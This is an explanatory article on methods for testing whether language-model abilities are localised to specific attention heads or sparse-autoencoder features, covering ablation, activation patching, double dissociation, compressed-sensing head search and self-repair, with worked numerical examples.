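# Evaluating whether language model features are localised to specific tasks

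## What it means for a feature to be localised to a task

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. A single network can do sums, translate, rhyme and answer geography questions, although nobody wrote separate code for any of these. Yet researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inside of such networks, often report that one ability depends on one small part of the model, such as some attention heads that serve only one task, or a few that carry truthfulness. This is a localisation claim. It has two halves, the second of which is easy to forget: the identified part carries the task or concept, and other parts do not carry it to the same degree.

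*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to arrive at the claim that a feature is localised to a task. Researchers can break the network into pieces and ask what each piece does, or they can start from a human concept and search for pieces that match it. Both require deciding what counts as a piece, and there are several options in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

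### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its own result to it. In the notation of Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, lightly adapted, layer ℓ does this:

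h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + MLP(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + …

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The terms a(ℓ,1), a(ℓ,2) and so on are the outputs of the layer's attention heads, which move information between token positions. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. MLP(ℓ) is the output of a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the logits into probabilities. All the numbers the model computes along the way are activations, which change with the text, while the weights stay the same.

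*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) points out that, because of this design, anything in the input that affects the output must be present in the residual stream, at some token position, after every layer. Information about a task therefore appears in many places in the model, so finding it in one of them is not surprising.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the text or task that the model represents. Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not divide naturally along architectural lines, and single neurons (individual entries in these lists of numbers) often respond to several unrelated things. Instead of treating each neuron as a feature, most researchers use the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, or to a few directions together. If v is a feature's direction, scaled to length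 one, the dot product h·v measures how strongly the feature is present.

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to find such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalises using many directions, or large amounts of them.

In a toy example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary holds three directions, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 4) then equals 2·d1 + 5·d3, because 2·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (2 + 3, 0 + 4). If d1 tends to be active on French text and d3 on rhymes, a researcher would describe this activation as a little French and a lot of rhyme. Neither neuron shows this on its own, since the first neuron's value of 5 combines 2 from French and 3 from rhyme. Subtracting the rhyme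 feature leaves (2, 0), which is only the French feature, while silencing the first neuron leaves (0, 4), which removes all of the French and some of the rhyme. However, 5·d1 + 4·d2 gives the same activation, and training favours the first decomposition only because its coefficients add up to 7 rather than 9.

### Three interventions and a probe

Let h stand for whichever activation a researcher has picked, be it a head's output, the residual stream at one position or the strength of a single feature. The three standard interventions are then:

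- Ablation: h ← 0
- Steering: h ← h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets how hard to push
- Activation patching: h ← h′, where h′ is the activation at the same place while the model processes another prompt

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "singular" or "plural", from a model's activations. It does not change the model.

Setting an activation to zero is arguably the least reliable of the three methods, even though it looks the cleanest. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, activations are seldom zero in normal operation, so performance may drop because the state is unfamiliar rather than because anything important was lost. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts reduces this problem somewhat, and patching reduces it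 more because the new value comes from a real text.

Activation patching also lets the experimenter choose what to vary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt reflect the landmark, the English language and the fact that a place name should follow. The experimenter can find the parts of the model that deal with the landmark by patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching from an Italian version of the original prompt picks out the parts that deal with the language of the text.

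### Five claims in one

"Arithmetic lives in these heads" bundles together at least five statements, and any of them can be true while others are false.

| Statement | Usual experiment | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable at this part | Train a probe there | The probe fails on new texts |
| The part is necessary | Ablate it, or patch in its state from a prompt without the task | The model does the task as well as before |
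| The part is sufficient | Patch its state into a prompt where the behaviour is absent, or steer | The behaviour does not appear |
| The part is specific to the task | Ablate it and test other tasks | Other tasks suffer about as much |
| No other place would do as well | Repeat the intervention on other parts of the same size | Another part gives an equal effect |

Readability is the weakest of these criteria, because a probe detects a correlation and the model may not use what the probe detects. Methods that train a direction to change the output have a related weakness. Arora and colleagues tested one, distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction whose patching shifts the model's answer most. On a model with a billion parameters, its average effect (a log odds-ratio) was 10.74, against 3.66 for a probe's direction. But the search was also good at making the model produce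 arbitrary answers unrelated to the grammar under study. After the researchers adjusted for that, the search scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24.

Necessity and sufficiency are separate properties of a component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which the output depends on two components. If the output needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring just one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If the output needs only one of the two, corrupting either one alone has no effect, and restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Real models contain the second arrangement: backup heads take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and in one case they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation that changes little therefore shows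 that the model can produce the behaviour without the component, but not that the component was unused before the ablation.

The problems of specificity and uniqueness predate language models. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber faced both in 1955 when writing about damage to the temporal lobes, and Davies names them in *Double Dissociation* (2010). The localisation question is whether the damaged area serves visual discrimination while other areas do not. The dedication question is whether it serves nothing else.

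Units chosen for a task can fail on both counts. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied a method from brain imaging to 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images. The method picked out the units most active on stories about false beliefs compared with stories about outdated photographs, and those most active on hard sums compared with easy ones. Setting the top 1% to zero did not reduce accuracy significantly more than zeroing random units. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the *least* active units did significantly more harm than zeroing the most active ones. Zeroing the "mathematics" units also damaged performance on three tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs more than zeroing the units chosen for that purpose did. The drawback of zeroing described above may account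 for some of this damage, but it applies to the chosen units and the controls alike.

No single experiment covers all five statements. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

### Fragile or separate?

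In a hypothetical example, a model scores 90 in both arithmetic and translation. Removing part A lowers its arithmetic score by 40 points and its translation score by only 2, so part A appears to be specific to arithmetic.

If removing part A of a model lowers its arithmetic score by about 40 points and its translation score by 2, this could equally mean that arithmetic is easier to disrupt. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the knee, but running puts more strain on it. Davies cites Karl Lashley's 1930 work on rats, in which destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, disrupted the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of up to half. Arithmetic may likewise be easier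 to disrupt than translation, since one wrong digit makes an answer wrong, while a translation with one clumsy word may still be acceptable. If removing random parts of the same size lowered both scores by about the same amounts as removing part A, the results would give no reason to single out part A.

A second part with the opposite pattern is much harder to explain away. Suppose that removing part B costs 3 points in arithmetic and 35 in translation:

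| Invented scores | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90 | 90 |
| Part A removed | 50 | 88 |
| Part B removed | 87 | 55 |

Teuber called this combination a double dissociation. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* credits Schmidt and Biafora with a short proof that it rules out both scores depending on a single shared resource, provided that neither score can fall when more of the resource is left. If there were such a resource, removing A would have to leave less of it than removing B, because arithmetic is worse without A than without B (50 against 87). But translation is worse without B than without A (55 against 88), so removing B would also have to leave less than removing A, which is a contradiction.

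A double dissociation requires comparing each task's score after one removal with the same task's score after the other. Comparing the two tasks within each removal proves far less, though the resulting pattern often passes for a double dissociation. Suppose light damage leaves arithmetic at 70 and translation at 80, and heavy damage leaves them at 40 and 30. Translation scores higher after light damage and arithmetic after heavy damage, but the loss of a single shared resource can explain both results if translation holds up for longer and then collapses. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), discusses such "resource artefacts" and finds them easy to produce in neural networks.

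Even the strict pattern does not prove that the model has separate modules. Bullinaria himself describes a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones that arose from damage spread across an entire network with no modules. Malharin and colleagues deleted random connections between the spelling units and the meaning units in 100 copies of a very simple network. At every level of damage, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. They used the looser criterion, so their result does not affect the proof. But it matters when someone searches hundreds of heads for the most lopsided effects, because among many random lesions, some will do more damage to one task and some to the other. The contrast between A and B therefore needs to be compared with the spread among random removals of the same size. Davies seems right that a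 double dissociation supports separate parts only as the best explanation, and only when the rival explanations do worse.

Whether a feature counts as localised also depends on what counts as a part of the network. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored each attempt with an index that rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage. In one type of network, removing sets of neurons gave an index of 0.00. Removing sets of directions from the same type of network gave 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they did not. A researcher who looked only at neurons would have reported no specialisation.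 Saha and colleagues also separated syntax from meaning in language models, but there they tested whether each set of directions groups similar sentences together. The result is evidence that syntax and meaning can be read from those directions, but it doesn't show whether the model needs them.

### What counts as a task

In this kind of research, a task such as "arithmetic" consists of a set of inputs, a contrasting set of corrupted inputs, the expected outputs and a measure of success, as Hanna and colleagues explain. The task may be named after a skill, but the experiment also fixes an answer format, a topic and a dataset. The part of the model that a researcher finds may be specific to the skill or to any of these other things.

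The first possible confound is format. If the arithmetic questions in the invented example were multiple-choice and the translations were free text, part A might be what the model uses to pick a letter. Asking the sums as open questions and the translations as multiple-choice would show whether it is. Opiełka and colleagues found a strong effect of format when they extracted vectors for simple relations, such as "give the opposite", from the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answers. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common. Adding the open-ended "opposite" vector while a large Llama model was completing "salty" raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the multiple-choice vector for the same relation raised the probability of an opening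 bracket by 53 percentage points.

The parts of a model that patching finds depend on which prompts are contrasted. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that handle the person but misses any that contribute "the answer is a country", because those do the same thing in both prompts. It would therefore be inaccurate for a researcher to call the result "the circuit for factual recall", since some of that circuit is missing.

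The dataset can matter even when the skill and format stay the same. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports on sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's text resemble that of a person with a given language impairment. The researchers searched for such sets separately on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich, and found some of the same heads both times. But only one of 18 sets produced its impairment on both tasks, and the shared heads alone never did.

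It is also unclear how broad a skill is. Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks of grammar and word form with five that need reasoning or knowledge, in five models. For each task they isolated a circuit, the smallest sub-network that can still do the task. The grammar circuits shared few components, even with each other. But when the researchers tested circuits on tasks other than their own, grammar circuits did better on other grammar tasks than on reasoning and knowledge tasks. Grammar in these models therefore looks like several tasks if we compare the circuits' components, but more like one if we compare what the circuits can do.

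## Removing a part and seeing which tasks suffer

Deleting a part of a model and rerunning the benchmarks is the most direct test of whether the model needs that part. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the attention heads of six Llama and Qwen models. They concluded that transformers are modular, with mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming each depending on a handful of heads out of hundreds or thousands. Their evidence is good for mathematics, at least in one model, but weaker for the other three abilities. Some similar studies have reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they compared different tasks.

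### Finding five heads among a thousand

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. A thorough search removes each head in turn, leaves out the one whose removal lowers the benchmark score most, and repeats the process with the remaining heads. Finding five heads this way takes 5,120 benchmark runs. One-shot greedy search takes 1,024 runs because it tests each head once and picks the top five. Bair and colleagues used as few as 100 runs by removing many heads at a time and then working out which of them had lowered the score.

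Each run uses a random mask, a list of heads whose output the researchers set to zero. For mathematics in this model, a mask covered 2% of the heads, or about 20, and the researchers balanced the masks so that every head was off about equally often. They scored each damaged model on 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, and described the results with the equation

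y = Φx + ε

Here y lists the scores, one per run. Φ is a table with a row for each run and a column for each head, with a 1 where the head was off and a 0 where it was on. The unknown x lists how much turning off each head changes the score, and ε is the part of the scores that Φx doesn't explain.

A hundred equations cannot fix 1,024 unknowns, so Bair and colleagues used the Lasso, a form of regression that prefers explanations with few non-zero numbers. It chooses x, together with a baseline score β₀, to minimise

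(1/2M) · ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

M is the number of runs, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x, and λ sets the weight of that sum. The first term is small when x fits the scores well, and the second is small when the values in x are close to zero. The heads with the most negative values in x are the candidates.

Suppose a model has six heads and scores 80 when intact. It scores 50 without heads 1, 2 and 3, 80 without heads 3, 4 and 5, 50 without heads 1, 5 and 6, and 80 without heads 2, 4 and 6. This would happen if removing head 1 lowered the score by 30 points and removing any other head had no effect. It would also happen if removing head 2 lowered the score by 30, removing head 5 did the same, and removing head 4 raised it by 30. The Lasso selects head 1 because the absolute values of the effects add up to 30 in the first case and 90 in the second.

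The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for any one task. If so, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k·log(N/k) rather than N, where k of the N heads are important. Additivity means that removing several heads together lowers performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Bair and colleagues treat interactions between heads as noise and argue that the method's success justifies this.

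The success is real, but the method can miss heads that stand in for each other. For example, removing either of two heads might leave the score unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 40 points. A mask covering 2% of heads has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of containing both, so a hundred masks would have only a 4% chance of catching the pair even once. The search therefore favours heads that have no backup. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which reused the method with 200 masks on a model with 1,152 heads, is more careful here. It calls the additive model "a ranking heuristic" and does not assume that heads act independently.

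The ranking is also noisy. With a hundred 2% masks, each head is off in only about two runs. Bair and colleagues treated the one-shot greedy results as correct and found that 100 runs recovered a third of the top five heads on average, and 300 runs recovered just over half. They say this is because only two heads matter much for mathematics, so noise determines which heads fill the other three places. That seems plausible, although variation between samples and seeds is a problem for localisation in general.

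### What the five heads cost

Removing the five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6 points, from 78.5 to about 38. Removing only two of them, L16H21 (layer 16, head 21) and L15H13 (layer 15, head 13), lowered it by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already found, by other methods, that one of these two heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Their finding makes it much less likely that the search picked these two heads by luck.

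Bair and colleagues did run a random-head baseline, but only on this model, and they report it in an appendix. It makes the result for mathematics more convincing:

| Points lost by Llama-3.1-8B | Five mathematics heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 6.0 |
| Arithmetic (plain sums) | 60.2 | −0.9 (a small gain) |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Removing the mathematics heads lowered scores on the general benchmarks no more than removing random heads did. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6 points, so that benchmark is somewhat fragile, but this cannot explain the 40-point drop from removing the mathematics heads.

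*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a stricter version of this comparison. It defines the effect of a set of heads S as

E(S) = r̄ − t

where t is the score without S and r̄ is the average score after removing equally many random heads from each of the same layers. Putting Bair and colleagues' numbers into the formula gives an effect of about 35 points. However, they do not describe matching their random heads by layer, and layers differ in how much damage they do.

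There is no random baseline for the other five models, or for swearing and rhyming in any model. This matters most where the effects are small or erratic. Removing five rhyming heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 18.3 points on rhyming and 2.7 on the general benchmarks, but the effect of removing five random heads is unknown. In the largest Qwen model, performance on swearing fell by 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2 across seeds.

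The swearing test also cannot distinguish a model that politely declines to answer from one that can no longer produce swear words. Bair and colleagues counted the swear words in replies to 12 prompts, such as a request for words to filter out of a website, and both models would score equally badly.

They also suggest that larger models localise their abilities more strongly. The mathematics results in the Llama family do not clearly support this. Removing the five heads lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 22.8 points from 32.9, a 69% drop, compared with 62% for the 3-billion model and 52% for the 8-billion one. Small models start with lower scores, so their absolute losses look smaller, but five heads are also a larger share of a small model.

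Bair and colleagues claim only that the task's heads are necessary. When they kept those heads and removed most of the others, the model did poorly. A drop in performance after zeroing a head also doesn't show that the head carries the task from one prompt to another. Quirke examines this with transfer tests on heads selected by ablation.

### Heads that serve everything, or only a format

Removing a single attention head can harm performance on nearly every task. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal heads and found three in Llama-3.1-8B, all in its first two layers. Without one of them, L1H29, the model often repeats a single sentence on word problems, and it answers every problem in one programming benchmark with a function that tests for prime numbers.

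The researchers filtered these heads out before reporting how specific the remaining ones were. That is a reasonable way to look for specialised heads, but it narrows the conclusion, because the heads that mathematics depends on most are not the specialised ones. Removing L1H29 alone lowers the model's GSM8K score by 77 points, nearly twice the drop from removing all five mathematics heads.

Even "universal" depends on the list of tasks:

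| Change in score (points) | GSM8K | HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | MMLU (exam questions) | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1H29 removed | −77.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 removed | −77.2 | −47.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

A researcher who compared GSM8K only with rhyming would call both L1H29 and L1H31 mathematics heads. Adding MMLU would correct this mistake for L1H29 but not for L1H31.

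Bair and colleagues searched for heads that matter for WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, removing head L0H14 lowered the score on the biology questions by 41 points, to about the level of guessing. The head is not specific to biosecurity, because removing it also lowered the MMLU score by 37 points. The removal hardly affected mathematics, code or rhyming, and the researchers concluded that the head serves knowledge questions in a multiple-choice format. Even that may be too broad, because the score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, did not fall at all.

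### How the comparison tasks shape the verdict

The four general benchmarks that Bair and colleagues use to show specificity are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K and the coding, swearing and rhyming tasks require the model to write. A head that helps the model write long answers could therefore be mistaken for a mathematics head. The arithmetic results rule this out for mathematics, because arithmetic is also multiple-choice and removing the GSM8K heads lowered performance on it even more than on GSM8K. Coding has no such check, since both coding benchmarks require written programs. The tables of results for individual benchmarks also leave blank the effect of removing the mathematics heads on coding and of removing the coding heads on mathematics, both of which are needed to show a double dissociation.

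Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, tested a narrower set of tasks. They studied retrieval heads, which help a model find facts in a long text. Their eight tasks each ask for a different fact from the annual reports that American companies file with the financial regulator. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the heads for each task, then removed each task's top heads in turn and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within each model, the damage spread widely to the other tasks.

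The damage done by removing a task's heads in one model hardly predicted the damage done by removing that task's heads in another (R² between 0.02 and 0.15, where 1 means perfect prediction). The tasks that collapsed were more consistent across models (R² between 0.18 and 0.59), as one would expect if some tasks are more fragile than others. The heads do matter, though. Restoring their normal outputs recovered much or nearly all of the lost probability of the right answer, while restoring the outputs of random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

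These findings are compatible with Bair and colleagues' result, although they seem to be the reverse of it. Bair and colleagues compared mathematics with reading and general knowledge, while Anand and colleagues compared finding one fact with finding another. When removing the GSM8K heads also damaged Arithmetic, Bair and colleagues took this as evidence that the heads serve mathematics in general. In Anand and colleagues' design, the same observation would have counted against specificity. Both results are consistent with heads being specific to a broad skill but not to a particular task within it.

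However, using very different tasks does not guarantee a task-specific result either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They defined each task's circuit as the heads and MLP layers that most often ranked in the top 10% for individual examples. Removing a task's own circuit caused a loss only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points larger than the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits, depending on how they had searched for the circuits.

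The size and type of the removed parts probably explain much of this. Bair and colleagues removed 0.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and no MLP layers. Li and Subramani removed much larger sets, and in two Gemma models one of their search methods returned circuits that were more than 93% MLP layers, which every task uses. When they removed individual neurons from the MLP layers instead, performance on each task fell far more when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's. But those neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example of the task, so they account for little of how the model does the task.

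The search method also had a large effect on which circuits were found. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the circuits one method found for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average, while the circuits two methods found for the same task scored only 0.23.

Removing heads selected on one task can also affect other tasks unevenly. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) selected heads using SST-2, a dataset for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In three Llama models, removing these heads brought accuracy close to zero on another set of film reviews and on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell less on two further datasets. In Yi-34B, a model from another family, the removal harmed performance on one of those two datasets but had little effect on the second set of film reviews. Someone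 who tested only one comparison dataset could have reported either a general or a specific effect, depending on the model.

A comparison task can also be too hard to reveal any damage. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, selected five heads in GPT-2 small for a copying task and used arithmetic as the comparison. The model got 0% of the sums right even before the heads were removed, so accuracy could not fall and the heads would have looked specific to copying. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can always fall. On copying problems not used to select the heads, removing the five heads lowered log-probability by 0.412, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But removing them also damaged arithmetic. The extra damage to copying, compared with arithmetic, was not clearly larger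 than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the heads did pass the test for specificity.

### When removing heads helps

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) show in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* that removing attention heads can improve a model's performance on a task, without any further training. This complicates the inference that a head "does" a task if removing it harms performance. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters on four benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they first removed every head individually, shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of these. They fixed the best combination before measuring its effect on new examples.

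All twelve combinations of model and benchmark showed a gain. The largest was for SmolLM3 on Arithmetic, which rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on Arithmetic and from 47.8% to 53.0% on the coding benchmark MBPP. The 13-point gain is clearly not luck, but some of the others are small enough to be partly luck. For example, SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on MBPP amounts to 8 problems out of 500.

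Nguyen and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how this could happen. A small attention network with three heads learns two tasks that share an input signal. Task A should ignore the signal, so its ideal weight is 0, while task B needs a weight of a. The network has to use the same weight for both, and training produces the compromise a/2. If a = 2, the weight is 1 and each task has a squared error of 1. Removing a head that carries only this signal changes the weight to 0, which lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4.

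They prove that training from small random starting weights concentrates each of three signals, the shared one and one useful signal for each task, in a single head chosen at random. The shared signal therefore has a (2/3)², or 4/9, chance of getting a head to itself. The proof shows that well-trained networks can contain heads that hold back a task, but not that this is why SmolLM3 got better at sums.

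Ablation measures a head's net effect on a task. A head may help with one step and interfere with another, so removing it could leave performance unchanged. A head can also be useful even if removing it improves performance on one task. In the mathematical model, the same head is essential to task B.

### Losing an ability or losing its expression

A falling score shows that the model no longer produces the right output, but it may still have the knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single sparse autoencoder feature for French stopped Gemma 3 from producing French, but the model still understood French and its MMLU score held up. The feature seems to affect which language the model writes in, with the knowledge of French somewhere else or spread more widely. Testing only French writing would have suggested that the model's French depends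 on one feature.

That result changes how one should read an earlier and more detailed study. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features of ten languages in two Gemma models and one Llama model. They gave each feature a score for each language, namely its average activation on text in that language minus its average activation on text in the other nine. They then removed the two highest-scoring features for a language by directional ablation:

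x′ = x − d̂(d̂·x)

Here x is the residual stream and d̂ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The formula removes the entire component of x along d̂, including anything that other features with partly overlapping directions contribute to it. In the earlier toy example, subtracting the rhyme feature from the activation (5, 4) left (2, 0), the French part alone. Directionally ablating rhyme leaves (1.28, −0.96), so it also changes the French part.

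Deng and colleagues found that, after the ablation, the model became much worse at predicting text in the target language and only slightly worse at predicting other languages. They describe this as the loss of one language's capabilities. However, they measured cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives probability p to the word that comes next. Suppose a French sentence continues with "chien", and the ablation lowers the probability of that word from 0.5 to 0.05 because the model now gives more probability to the English "dog". The loss on that word rises by 2.3 even if the model can still understand the sentence, so a higher loss does not show that the model has lost its ability to process French.

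Deng and colleagues also found that when they put a French noun after the start of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun and the French feature less active. This suggests that the features track the expected language. It fits with a feature that affects production and leaves comprehension alone, although they did not test comprehension.

They also found that, in some layers, removing two French features together harmed the prediction of French more than their separate effects added together. For Spanish and Japanese, the effects did add up. The French result is a reason not to assume additivity elsewhere. The features were also less specific to French than their labels suggest, since in six layers of the smaller Gemma model the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

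*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that tests of a model's output cannot show whether a feature is gone or only suppressed. Setting features to zero may not even suppress knowledge reliably. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that zeroing features was ineffective and that the researchers had to set them to negative values, which is closer to steering the model away from a topic than to removing a part.

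### Why zero and average can name different heads

An attention head's output on input x is a = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average output over many texts and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation replaces the output with μ and so removes only δ(x).

Suppose one head's output is always between 9.9 and 10.1, and another's varies between −3 and 3 with an average of zero. Zero ablation of the first head removes a constant that later layers may rely on, and could ruin the model. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which changes almost nothing because the head carries almost no information about the text. For the second head, the two methods are identical. The first head may therefore rank highest under zero ablation and the second under mean ablation.

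Which ranking is right depends on the question. Setting a head's output to zero is a fair test of whether the model can run without that head. For a localisation claim, replacing the output with its average is usually better, because the claim is about information that differs between inputs. But mean ablation also has practical problems. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that its versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads.

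Bair and colleagues tested their five mathematics heads with both zero and mean ablation. GSM8K scores fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, so these heads do carry information that varies with the problem. However, they had already selected these heads using zero ablation, so the test does not show that a search using mean ablation would have found the same five. The universal heads would be a more interesting test. One of them, L0H31, attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text marker, which is always the same, so its output may be close to constant.

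*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the different kinds of ablation on a single scale. It compares two statements that are alike except that one is true and the other is false. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, because zero is twice as far from the midpoint of 4 as the false statement's value is. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. Removing this neuron by setting it to zero would therefore push the model towards "false" in both cases.

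A coding error can change the result even more. In GPT-2, a matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer before they join the residual stream, so the experimenter has to zero a head's output before the mixing. Huang found an existing program that did the zeroing after the mixing, which deleted part of every head's contribution. None of the program's top five heads were in the correct top five.

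### Why a curve says more than one figure

A 40-point drop in score after removing five heads doesn't show whether the ability is concentrated in one place. The first head might account for 38 of those points, in which case it is. Or each head might account for 8, and removing each of the next ten might lower the score by another 8, in which case the ability is spread out. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) distinguishes such cases by ranking all the heads, removing the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on until none remain, and plotting the score at each step. It compares the result with five random rankings, which also show how many heads can be removed, whichever they are, before the model breaks.

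Bair and colleagues give the first five steps for Llama-3.1-8B, from a single run:

| Points lost after removing | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.1 | 30.7 | 33.8 | 39.6 | 48.4 |
| Swearing | 81.8 | 75.0 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 18.6 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 37.2 | 34.5 |

Swearing depends almost entirely on one head, which all four of Bair and colleagues' search methods ranked first. Mathematics also has one dominant head, but removing the second to fifth heads lowers performance by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. These drops grow with each head, which does not fit the diminishing returns that Bair and colleagues describe.

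The shape of a curve also depends on the order in which heads are removed. Removing the first coding head in the list lowered performance by only 1.4 points, while removing all five lowered it by 16. The small first drop is not evidence that coding is spread evenly, because the head that both greedy searches had ranked first was only third in this list. Comparing two kinds of head also becomes harder as the curves get longer. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that its two sets of heads overlapped more as they grew, so the researchers had to exclude the shared heads to see what each kind contributed.

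### Later layers that compensate

Increasing steps like those for GSM8K can arise when other parts of the model make up for the first losses but can't make up for later ones. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and the backup heads mentioned earlier are an example. Wang and colleagues described such heads in GPT-2 small in 2022, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and when the researchers removed them, the backups took over part of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup's direct contribution to the right name over the wrong one rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal, while a random head's stayed near zero.

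In 2023 McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads. McDougall and colleagues found one mechanism for it in GPT-2 small, where one head lowers the score of whichever word the model is about to predict. If a researcher removes the heads that support a word, this head suppresses the word less, which partly hides the damage. Rushing and Nanda later studied self-repair more systematically. They attributed some of it to the rescaling of the residual stream, which makes the remaining contributions count for more, and some to neurons in late layers. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

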